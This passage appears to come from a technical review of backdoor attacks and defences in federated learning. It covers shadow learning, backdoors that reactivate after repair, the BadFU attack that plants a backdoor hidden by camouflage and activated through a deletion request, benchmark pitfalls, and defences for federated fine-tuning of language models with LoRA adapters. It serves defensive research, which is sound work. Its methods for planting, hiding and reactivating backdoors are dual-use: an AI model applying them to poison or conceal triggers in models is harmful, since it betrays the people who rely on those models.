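The paper tested eight defences, including FLAME, Multi-Krum and norm clipping, for 12,000 rounds with 3% malicious clients. On EMNIST, the ASR eventually approached 100% with every defence. It ended at around 100% on CIFAR-10, 85% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on Tiny ImageNet. These models were trained from scratch, but the ASR of a repaired model would presumably also rise if training continued with the same clients. A test that stops after a few hundred rounds could miss this rise.

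### A second model that trains only briefly

The paper's own defence, *shadow learning*, accepts that a model in continuous training will become backdoored. It relies on a difference in learning speed. With 3% malicious clients on EMNIST, the model reached 99% clean accuracy while the ASR was still at most 1%, so stopping early would have kept the backdoor out. With 25% malicious clients, the model learned the backdoor first. The server therefore has to filter out most attackers before early stopping can work:

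1. All clients, including the attackers, continuously train a *backbone model*.
2. Once the backbone's accuracy on the attacker's target class has settled, each client sends the server the average internal representation of its images with that label. The server excludes clients whose averages are outliers.
3. The remaining clients train a *shadow model* from random weights and stop when its accuracy on the target class levels off.
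4. In use, the backbone labels every image. If its answer is the target class, the shadow model makes the final decision.
5. If the backbone's accuracy on the target class later shifts by more than two percentage points from one round to the next, the server starts a new shadow model.

If the attacker's target is "bird", the backbone will label a car with the trigger as "bird". The shadow model then classifies the image and should label it "car", because few poisoned updates went into it. If the backbone labels an image "ship", the system keeps that label, since the backdoor can only produce "bird".

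The table compares the ASR after 1,200 rounds with that of the best competing defence in each setting.

| Data | 15% malicious: shadow learning | 15% malicious: best other defence | 45% malicious: shadow learning | 45% malicious: best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 0.7% | 98.7% | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4% | 75.8% | 18.7% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.7% | 79.8% | 22.5% | 82.5% |
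| Tiny ImageNet | 7.2% | 55.2% | 15.2% | 62.8% |

These differences are large, but the conditions were favorable because the clients' data was IID and the server knew both the target class and the share of malicious clients. Knowing the target class mattered less than one might expect. When the server trained a shadow model for each candidate class on EMNIST, the ASR stayed near zero with up to nine candidates and rose somewhat with all ten.

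Non-IID data is a bigger problem. When each EMNIST client held one writer's characters, the ASR was between 3% and 11%. It was between 57% and 74% if clients sent a single average over all their images, which reveals less about them. Changes in the data over time can also defeat the defence. In one test, honest clients dropped to one image of the target digit each, while attackers kept ten backdoor images each, so 64% of the images with that label were poisoned. The ASR rose to 75%. Stopping the shadow model sooner reduced it to 34% and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point.

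Shadow learning also assumes that attackers poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, which excludes model replacement. The server needs each client's averages and updates separately, so the method as tested doesn't work with secure aggregation.

### Backdoors that return after a little training

Even without continuous attacks, a repaired model may be unusually easy to poison again. Min, Qin and colleagues (*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, 2024) repaired centrally trained CIFAR-10 models, then trained them for five passes on 1,000 images. Depending on the attack, one to ten of these images carried the original trigger and the attacker's label. The table gives averages over four attacks on an 18-layer network.

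| Repair | ASR after the repair | ASR after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Zeng and colleagues' unlearning | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Fine-tuning (FT-SAM) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Fine-tuning (FST) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Trigger reconstruction (BTI-DBF) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Unlearning with the attacker's real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| None (the model never had a backdoor) | 0.7% | 2.7% |

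In the control, shown in the last row, a handful of poisoned images was not enough to teach a clean model the backdoor, so the repaired models must have kept something of the old one. Min and colleagues chose the number of images to make this comparison possible, because ten images with the simplest trigger would have substantially raised even a clean model's ASR. The experiment doesn't show that a backdoor returns through training on clean data alone. The nearest evidence for that is Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image classifier, whose ASR dipped and then recovered during honest training, but nobody had repaired that model.

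To find out what the repairs had left behind, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of the repaired model, $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

At $t$ = 1 the mixture is the repaired model, and lowering $t$ moves it back towards the backdoored one. With the ordinary repairs, the ASR tended to rise above 20% once $t$ fell below 0.5. After unlearning with the real trigger, the ASR was at most 2% at $t$ = 0.5 and rose only when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs leave the model too close to the backdoored one, so a little training on poisoned data restores the backdoor.

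Min and colleagues' remedy, *path-aware minimisation* (PAM), pushes the model further from the backdoored one. At each step of the repair, the defender moves a copy of the current model part of the way back towards the backdoored model, uses reconstructed triggers to work out how to correct the copy, and applies that correction to the current model. PAM kept the average attack success rate (ASR) at 4.6% after further training and lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points. However, they used different step sizes for different attacks on CIFAR-10, and a defender wouldn't know which attack to tune for.

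According to *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), PAM fails to prevent reactivation for three attacks, Refool, SIG and Narcissus. With the paper's own method, BI-BAU, the average attack success rate after reactivation was 12.5%.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which processes images and text. After fine-pruning or CLP, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high ASR. The ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses. The comparison did not include a never-backdoored model, so some of the increase may be a new backdoor rather than the return of the old one.

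### Altered triggers

An attacker who can't retrain the repaired model can still change the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, searched for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work again. On CIFAR-10, the original triggers had an average ASR of 4.4% after FT-SAM. The altered ones reached 96.0% if the attacker knew the model's weights and 75.1% if they could only query it.

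These figures overstate how much of the backdoor survived. Zhu and colleagues also ran the same attack on clean CIFAR-10 models. With access to the weights, it succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean models and an average of 93.9% on repaired ones. With queries only, the rates were 57.0% on clean models and 59.9% on repaired ones. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from ordinary adversarial perturbations. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, where the attack with access to the weights succeeded 39.8% of the time on clean models and 71.0% on repaired ones.

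Min and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They trained a small network to produce changes that made the repaired model behave like its re-poisoned version, and penalized it for changes that also fooled a model repaired with the real trigger. This raised the ASR on repaired models by 66 percentage points on average, while the ASR on clean models stayed low. Changes designed for one repair method worked less well on others, where the ASR averaged 32%. These results are stronger evidence that the old backdoor was still partly there.

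### Would this happen in federated learning?

All these reactivation experiments used centralised models. The retraining results would carry over to federated learning only if the repair left the model close to its backdoored state and the effects of the poisoned training survived averaging with honest updates. Repairs that edit a finished model, such as pruning, might well meet the first condition. Retraining from scratch without the attacker would not, because the new model never had the backdoor.

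The second condition is less certain. The centralised tests used five poisoned images in 1,000, or 0.5%. In a federated round with ten clients who hold 500 images each, the same share would be 25 images, which a single attacker could easily supply. But the poisoned images in the centralised tests affected the whole model directly, whereas a federated attacker's update is one of ten, so the attacker might need to scale it up or take part repeatedly.

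Altered triggers carry over more easily because they involve no averaging. An attacker enrolled as a client also receives the repaired model's weights whenever the server selects that client, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on queries.

### A deletion request that activates a backdoor

*BadFU* exploits federated unlearning. A malicious client trains on backdoor images, which carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and on *camouflage* images, which carry the same trigger but their correct labels. The camouflage images train the model not to rely on the trigger, and averaging with honest clients' updates weakens the remaining backdoor. After training, the client asks the server to remove the camouflage images' influence from the model. If the server complies, nothing counteracts the backdoor images.

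*BadFU* reports experiments with five clients, one of them malicious, and non-IID data. The malicious client's backdoor images made up less than 2% of all training data. The table gives the ASR for a pixel trigger before and after the deletion request. FedEraser is an unlearning method that adjusts stored updates instead of retraining from scratch.

| Data and network | Before deletion | After retraining | After FedEraser |
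|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 24.1% | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 19.9% | 92.0% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.6% | 99.3% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 11.3% | 91.0% | 49.2% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. Retraining activated the backdoor most reliably because it removed the camouflage completely. When an honest client asked for its data to be deleted, the attack success rate fell slightly, so that request didn't accidentally activate the backdoor.

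An ASR of 11% to 24% before deletion would look suspicious to anyone who knew the trigger, but robust averaging hid the backdoor better. When the server aggregated by the median, the ASR rose from 1.1% before the deletion request to 84.0% after it on MNIST, and from 6.6% to 96.3% on CIFAR-10. Even a defender who knew the exact trigger could have tested the MNIST model before the request and concluded that it was clean. That conclusion would have been correct for that model, but unlearning produces a different model, trained in effect on different data.

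The setting favoured the attacker, who was one of only five clients and held most of the images of the target class. A single client among thousands of phones would have far less influence, and *BadFU* acknowledges that the attack would then need stronger poisoning.

### What an operator should do after a repair

The first precaution is to exclude known attackers before any fine-tuning. If the operator only suspects certain clients, it can select them less often, which slows the backdoor's return but doesn't prevent it. This works even under secure aggregation because the server still chooses which clients take part.

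Deletion requests need similar care. If a client wants only some of its images forgotten, the operator could retrain without any of that client's data, which would remove the backdoor images along with the camouflage. However, this would also discard the rest of an honest client's contribution, and it would not help if different clients held the backdoor and camouflage images.

The operator should also repeat its tests during later rounds and after every unlearning request. If it knows the trigger, it can keep a set of images stamped with that trigger to test with. With 50 images, a backdoor that works 10% of the time would escape notice in 0.5% of tests, but one that works 2% of the time would escape in 36%. A more demanding test is to train a copy of the repaired model on a few poisoned images, as Min and colleagues did, and check whether it learns the backdoor much faster than a clean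 model would.

Retesting is much less reliable when the defender doesn't know the trigger. In the *BadFU* experiments, Neural Cleanse missed both the hidden backdoor and an ordinary one in a federated CIFAR-10 model, and it flagged a harmless class in a clean model. Clients can keep voting on new models, but they may not notice a backdoor that builds up slowly.

Finally, the operator should keep earlier global models so that it can go back if a test fails. At 10 MB each, every hundredth model from a 12,000-round run would take up only 1.2 GB. The saved models should go back thousands of rounds, because leakage may have begun that long before anyone notices it. After an attack like BadFU, however, returning to the model from before the deletion request may only stop the backdoor from working. That model still contains the data that the client asked the server to forget, so the operator would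 still have to carry out the deletion.

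## How far can the reported results be trusted?

Most published results show that a defence worked in one experimental setup. The same defence can look useless if experimenters change who takes part in each round or when they stop measuring. Large comparisons have shown how much these choices matter, but they mostly cover defences other than voting, pruning and unlearning.

### The same attacks under equal conditions

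BackFed, a set of standardised tests by Dao and colleagues, includes 14 attacks and 17 defences. Nine of the defences change how the server combines updates, six look for suspicious updates, one treats the global model after aggregation, and one runs on the clients. In the main image experiments, 10% of the clients are malicious and the server has no clean data. The attack starts once the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, and training then continues for another 300 rounds without attackers.

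The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 for a fixed pixel trigger, averaged over 30 rounds. In the one-round attack, malicious clients scale up their updates. In the repeated attack, they send poisoned updates of normal size whenever the server selects them.

| Aggregation rule | One-round attack | Repeated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values) | 0.8% | 82.6% |
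| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |

The ranking of the defenses is almost reversed when the attack changes. Trimming and clipping stop large updates but not ordinary-looking ones. Krum, which selects updates that lie close together, fails when several scaled-up malicious updates resemble one another. Accurate results from only one of these attacks could therefore support recommending either Krum or clipping, depending on which attack was tested.

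Results for defences that work on the global model also depend on the attacks used to test them. Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe against backdoors planted in a single round, so its detection rates are weak evidence of how well it would detect repeated, unscaled attacks. FLIP was tested against both single-round and continuous attacks, and did much worse against the continuous ones.

Dao and colleagues also contradict the original results for DBA, the attack that divides a trigger among several clients. With the same number of trigger pixels, DBA reached an ASR of 38% on CIFAR-10, while a fixed trigger reached 58%. On FEMNIST, DBA reached only 0.2%. The original experiments had the attackers take part in the same round, but when ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, it picks four or more attackers in fewer than 1% of rounds. DBA's ASR recovered when Dao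 and colleagues recreated the original conditions. Wu and colleagues' pruning tests also used DBA with every client taking part in every round, which favours the attacker.

Some differences come from mistakes in published code. Most attacks add the trigger after preprocessing, although a real attacker can only alter the image beforehand. The Neurotoxin code trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, which may exaggerate its success. In the A3FL code, Dao and colleagues found pixel values between −2 and 2 where they say only 0 to 1 is possible, and correcting this weakened the attack considerably. Such values would not surprise me if preprocessing had scaled the pixels to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as is common, so this correction is worth rechecking.

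### Settings that can change a result

The number of clients matters because averaging dilutes each update. If a federation has ten clients and all take part in every round, a single attacker contributes a tenth of every average. With ten attackers among 100 clients and ten selected per round, the average share is the same, but about a third of rounds have no attacker, which gives the honest clients regular chances to overwrite the backdoor. A larger share of attackers leaves fewer such chances. Shadow learning, for example, did clearly worse with 45% malicious clients than with 15%.

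A Dirichlet parameter describes how the clients' data differs, but not whether the attackers all train on the same poisoned dataset. Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin and Chameleon depend on the attackers sharing a dataset. When the datasets differ, the attackers' updates point in different directions and change more of the weights that honest clients use. The original tests of both attacks used a shared dataset, so the long backdoor lifespans they reported may not hold when each attacker uses its own data.

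The server's learning rate affects persistence too. A high rate lets attackers plant the backdoor faster, but honest updates also erase it faster afterwards. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. In their comparison, the fixed-trigger backdoor lasted 263 rounds with plain averaging and six with the median. They set the rate to 0.1 for every defence that uses one, but don't list those defences. If plain averaging used the low rate and the median did not, the learning rate could explain much of the gap.

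Experiments also start from very different models. BackFed's CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 74% when the attack began, while BaFFLe's had more than 90%. Rieger and colleagues attacked much earlier in training, when an unusual round is harder to notice but a backdoor also fades sooner.

The results also depend on when measurement stops. RobustLR, a defence that reverses some of the changes to the model, kept one backdoor's average attack success rate (ASR) at 2.8% over the final 30 rounds of the attack. But the ASR reached 100% at some point in the experiment, and the reported lifespan was 133 rounds at a threshold of 50%. These numbers are consistent only if the backdoor became effective again after the attackers left. Several other lifespans in BackFed are 299 rounds because the experiment ended then.

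### What defence papers tend to leave out

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) examined 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading security and AI conferences. Most of the defences were tested on three datasets, one to three types of network and one to five attacks. About 73% were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, and about 5% reported the defence's running time.

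The paper also reports more than 3,000 of its own experiments on centrally trained image models. Many defences that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet-1K, either leaving the backdoor in place or destroying clean accuracy. Zeng and colleagues' unlearning method was one of the repairs that did well on CIFAR-10 in Min and colleagues' tests, but in these experiments it left an average clean accuracy of only about 40% on CIFAR-100, even when nobody had poisoned the data. Some other defences kept clean accuracy at around 80%.

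These results probably underestimate some methods, because Abad and colleagues used the default settings instead of tuning them for the new data. But an operator who doesn't know the trigger couldn't use the attack success rate to tune a defence either.

The federated methods have similar gaps. The only photographs used to test BaFFLe, client-vote pruning and FLIP come from CIFAR-10. Tests against adaptive attackers are also scarce. The methods may still work on harder data, but there is little reason to assume so.

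Small differences between some of the reported figures mean very little because they may be due to chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times and found that clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half. BaFFLe's detection rates are based on about ten attacks per setting, and the pruning results for individual digits may come from single training runs.

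### Who ran the baseline?

Authors usually know their own method best and have more reason to tune it than to tune competing ones. This can unintentionally make an older defence look worse than it is. In the EDBA experiments, for instance, FLAME reduced a simple fixed-trigger attack to an ASR of 9% on CIFAR-10. In BackFed, the ASR under FLAME was 84%, higher than with no defence, and FLAME caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates. Both figures may be right, since the attacks and settings differ, but neither can be assumed to hold for FLAME under other conditions.

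The same caution applies to the poor results of BaFFLe in the CrowdGuard paper, Neural Cleanse in the SCRUB-FL tests and client-vote pruning in Fang and Chen's tests. A poor result under new conditions is more credible if the baseline first roughly reproduces its original result under the original conditions.

BackFed's comparisons are more valuable because it introduces no new defence of its own. However, it reports no results for client voting, pruning, unlearning or trigger reconstruction, and there is still no independent comparison of these methods under equal conditions. Dao and colleagues also warn that their code, too, may contain errors.

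### What would a clean model do?

Even a model without a backdoor sometimes gives the attacker's label. The relevant quantity is therefore the difference

$$\text{excess ASR} = \text{ASR}_{\text{repaired}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}$$

where the clean model comes from the same kind of training without the attackers and sees the same triggered inputs. In Wu and colleagues' unlearning test on IMDB reviews, for example, the excess was slightly negative, although the ASR itself was well above zero.

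The correction can be much larger if the attacker optimises the trigger. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers reached an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any client had sent a poisoned update. Those successes did not depend on a backdoor, so removing one cannot be expected to bring the ASR to zero.

This also makes the usual definition of lifespan unreliable, because a trigger that already works 60% of the time on a clean model can stay above the 50% ASR threshold forever without any backdoor surviving. This may partly explain the long lifespans of optimised triggers in BackFed. The triggers in PerDoor and EDBA should also be tested on a clean model.

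### What each method requires

A good result is useful only to an operator who can meet the method's requirements. The table gives one example of each of the five approaches: BaFFLe, client-vote pruning, Wu and colleagues' subtraction with distillation, FLIP, and SCRUB-FL.

| Approach | Individual updates | Clean data | Attacker's identity | Extra client work | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
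| Client validation | Not needed | Labelled data held by honest clients | Not needed | Download earlier models and test the new one in each selected round | Compatible |
| Federated pruning | Not needed | Clients' data, plus a small labelled set on the server or accuracy reports from clients | Not needed | One report after training, then about ten rounds if the server fine-tunes | Compatible, but the server can't check individual reports |
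| Update subtraction | A total for each client | Unlabelled images on the server, nearly free of the trigger | Needed | None | Not compatible in the ordinary form |
| Trigger reconstruction | Not needed | Labelled images held by honest clients | Not needed | Search for patches and train on them in each selected round | Compatible |
| Server purification | Not needed, but clients send image generators | 500 labelled images on the server | Not needed | Flag images and train a generator in each selected round | Compatible in principle |

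Other methods of the same kind can have different requirements. For example, CrowdGuard's validators need every client's model, while activation capping with MMAC requires nothing from the clients.

### Language models and adapters

Organisations that fine-tune a large language model together rarely exchange the whole model. They usually use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains a small *adapter* made of two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$:

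$$W = W_0 + \frac{c}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ sets how narrow the matrices are, and $c$ is a fixed constant. For Llama 2 with 6.7 billion parameters, a rank of 32 leaves about 17 million parameters to train, or 0.25% of the total. The server averages the clients' adapters instead of their full models.

Most recent defences for this setting act before the averaging. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare the directions of the clients' updates and exclude outliers from the resulting network of similarities. They observed that malicious updates resemble one another more than honest ones do. They tested three models of about seven billion parameters with ten clients, up to four of them malicious.

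The FedGraph results show why the clean rate, measured without the trigger, matters. One attack was supposed to make the model answer harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Without a defence, Llama answered them 48% of the time with the trigger and 44% without it. The trigger did not raise the rate in eight of the 15 combinations of model and attack method. FedGraph largely stopped the harmful answers, but most of what it stopped was a general loss of safety rather than a backdoor.

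The correction can also make a defence look better. Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that FedGraph consistently brings the ASR below 10%, but it was between 29% and 50% in the tests where the attacker wanted a wrong sentiment label. The rate was between 30% and 50% even without the trigger, so the trigger had little effect left.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) applies client voting to language models. Its method, CHORUS, works without a server. Each participant gives a neighbour's adapter an example in which a made-up trigger word leads to a refusal, then checks how readily the adapter copies this behaviour. Adapters with a refusal backdoor copy it more often, even though the made-up word isn't the attacker's trigger. The participants who received the same adapter then vote on it. Another test looks for refusal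 sentences that the adapter has memorised.

With 16 participants and one attacker, CHORUS reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. Biswas and colleagues compared this with a perfect defence that always rejects the attacker, and the largest difference was 0.55 percentage points, or three refusals in 540 answers. The perfect defence is a much better reference than an ASR of zero, because a clean model also refuses some requests. In the undefended runs, the ASR looked normal for about ten of the 24 rounds before it climbed above 50%, so an experiment that stopped early could have missed the attack.

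The comparison with AlignIns, an existing detector, is less informative. Biswas and colleagues adapted it so that each participant rejects one of its three neighbours' adapters per round, although most participants had no malicious neighbour. Even if AlignIns always identified the attacker, this rule would make it reject 12 of the 42 honest adapters (29%), so much of its reported false-alarm rate of 34% to 37% comes from the adaptation. On one dataset, AlignIns left an average ASR of 23% with a standard deviation of 37 points over three runs, which is consistent with two runs at about 2% and one at about 66%.

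Poisoned text can also reach honest clients through public or crowdsourced data. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) poisoned a tenth of each affected client's data. Raising the share of affected clients from 10% to 40% increased the attack success rate (ASR) from less than 1% to more than 60%. Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates, kept the ASR near zero while fewer than half the clients were affected, but failed beyond that.

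In *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), clients remove suspicious examples before training begins. In the main tests, which used evenly distributed data, this filtering caught 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero. It only helps if the clients are honest. The paper compared the method with data filters and robust aggregation rules, but not with repairing the global model, which would be an obvious alternative when poison is spread so widely.

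Whole-model removal has hardly been tested on federated language models. The nearest result is in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, where clients fine-tuned the final model on their own clean data and gradually suppressed a backdoor the server had planted. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes a server that fine-tunes the aggregated model on examples it generates itself, but this restores general safety behaviour and does not target a trigger. *Lethe* (2025) covers removing backdoors from a single language model after an outside company has fine-tuned it, and *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) covers reactivation after repairs to LoRA adapters, but neither tests federated training.

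The image methods would also need substantial changes. BaFFLe compares errors by class, which open-ended answers don't have, and FLIP adjusts the colours of pixels, while words can't be changed in such small steps. If the server averages LoRA's two matrices separately, subtracting one client's matrices doesn't remove exactly what that client contributed to the model, because the model uses the product of the two. For example, if two clients send $A = B = 1$ and $A = B = 3$, their products average 5, but the product of the averaged matrices is 2 × 2 = 4. The operator can always discard the whole adapter, which removes any backdoor it contains along with everything else the clients have taught the model.
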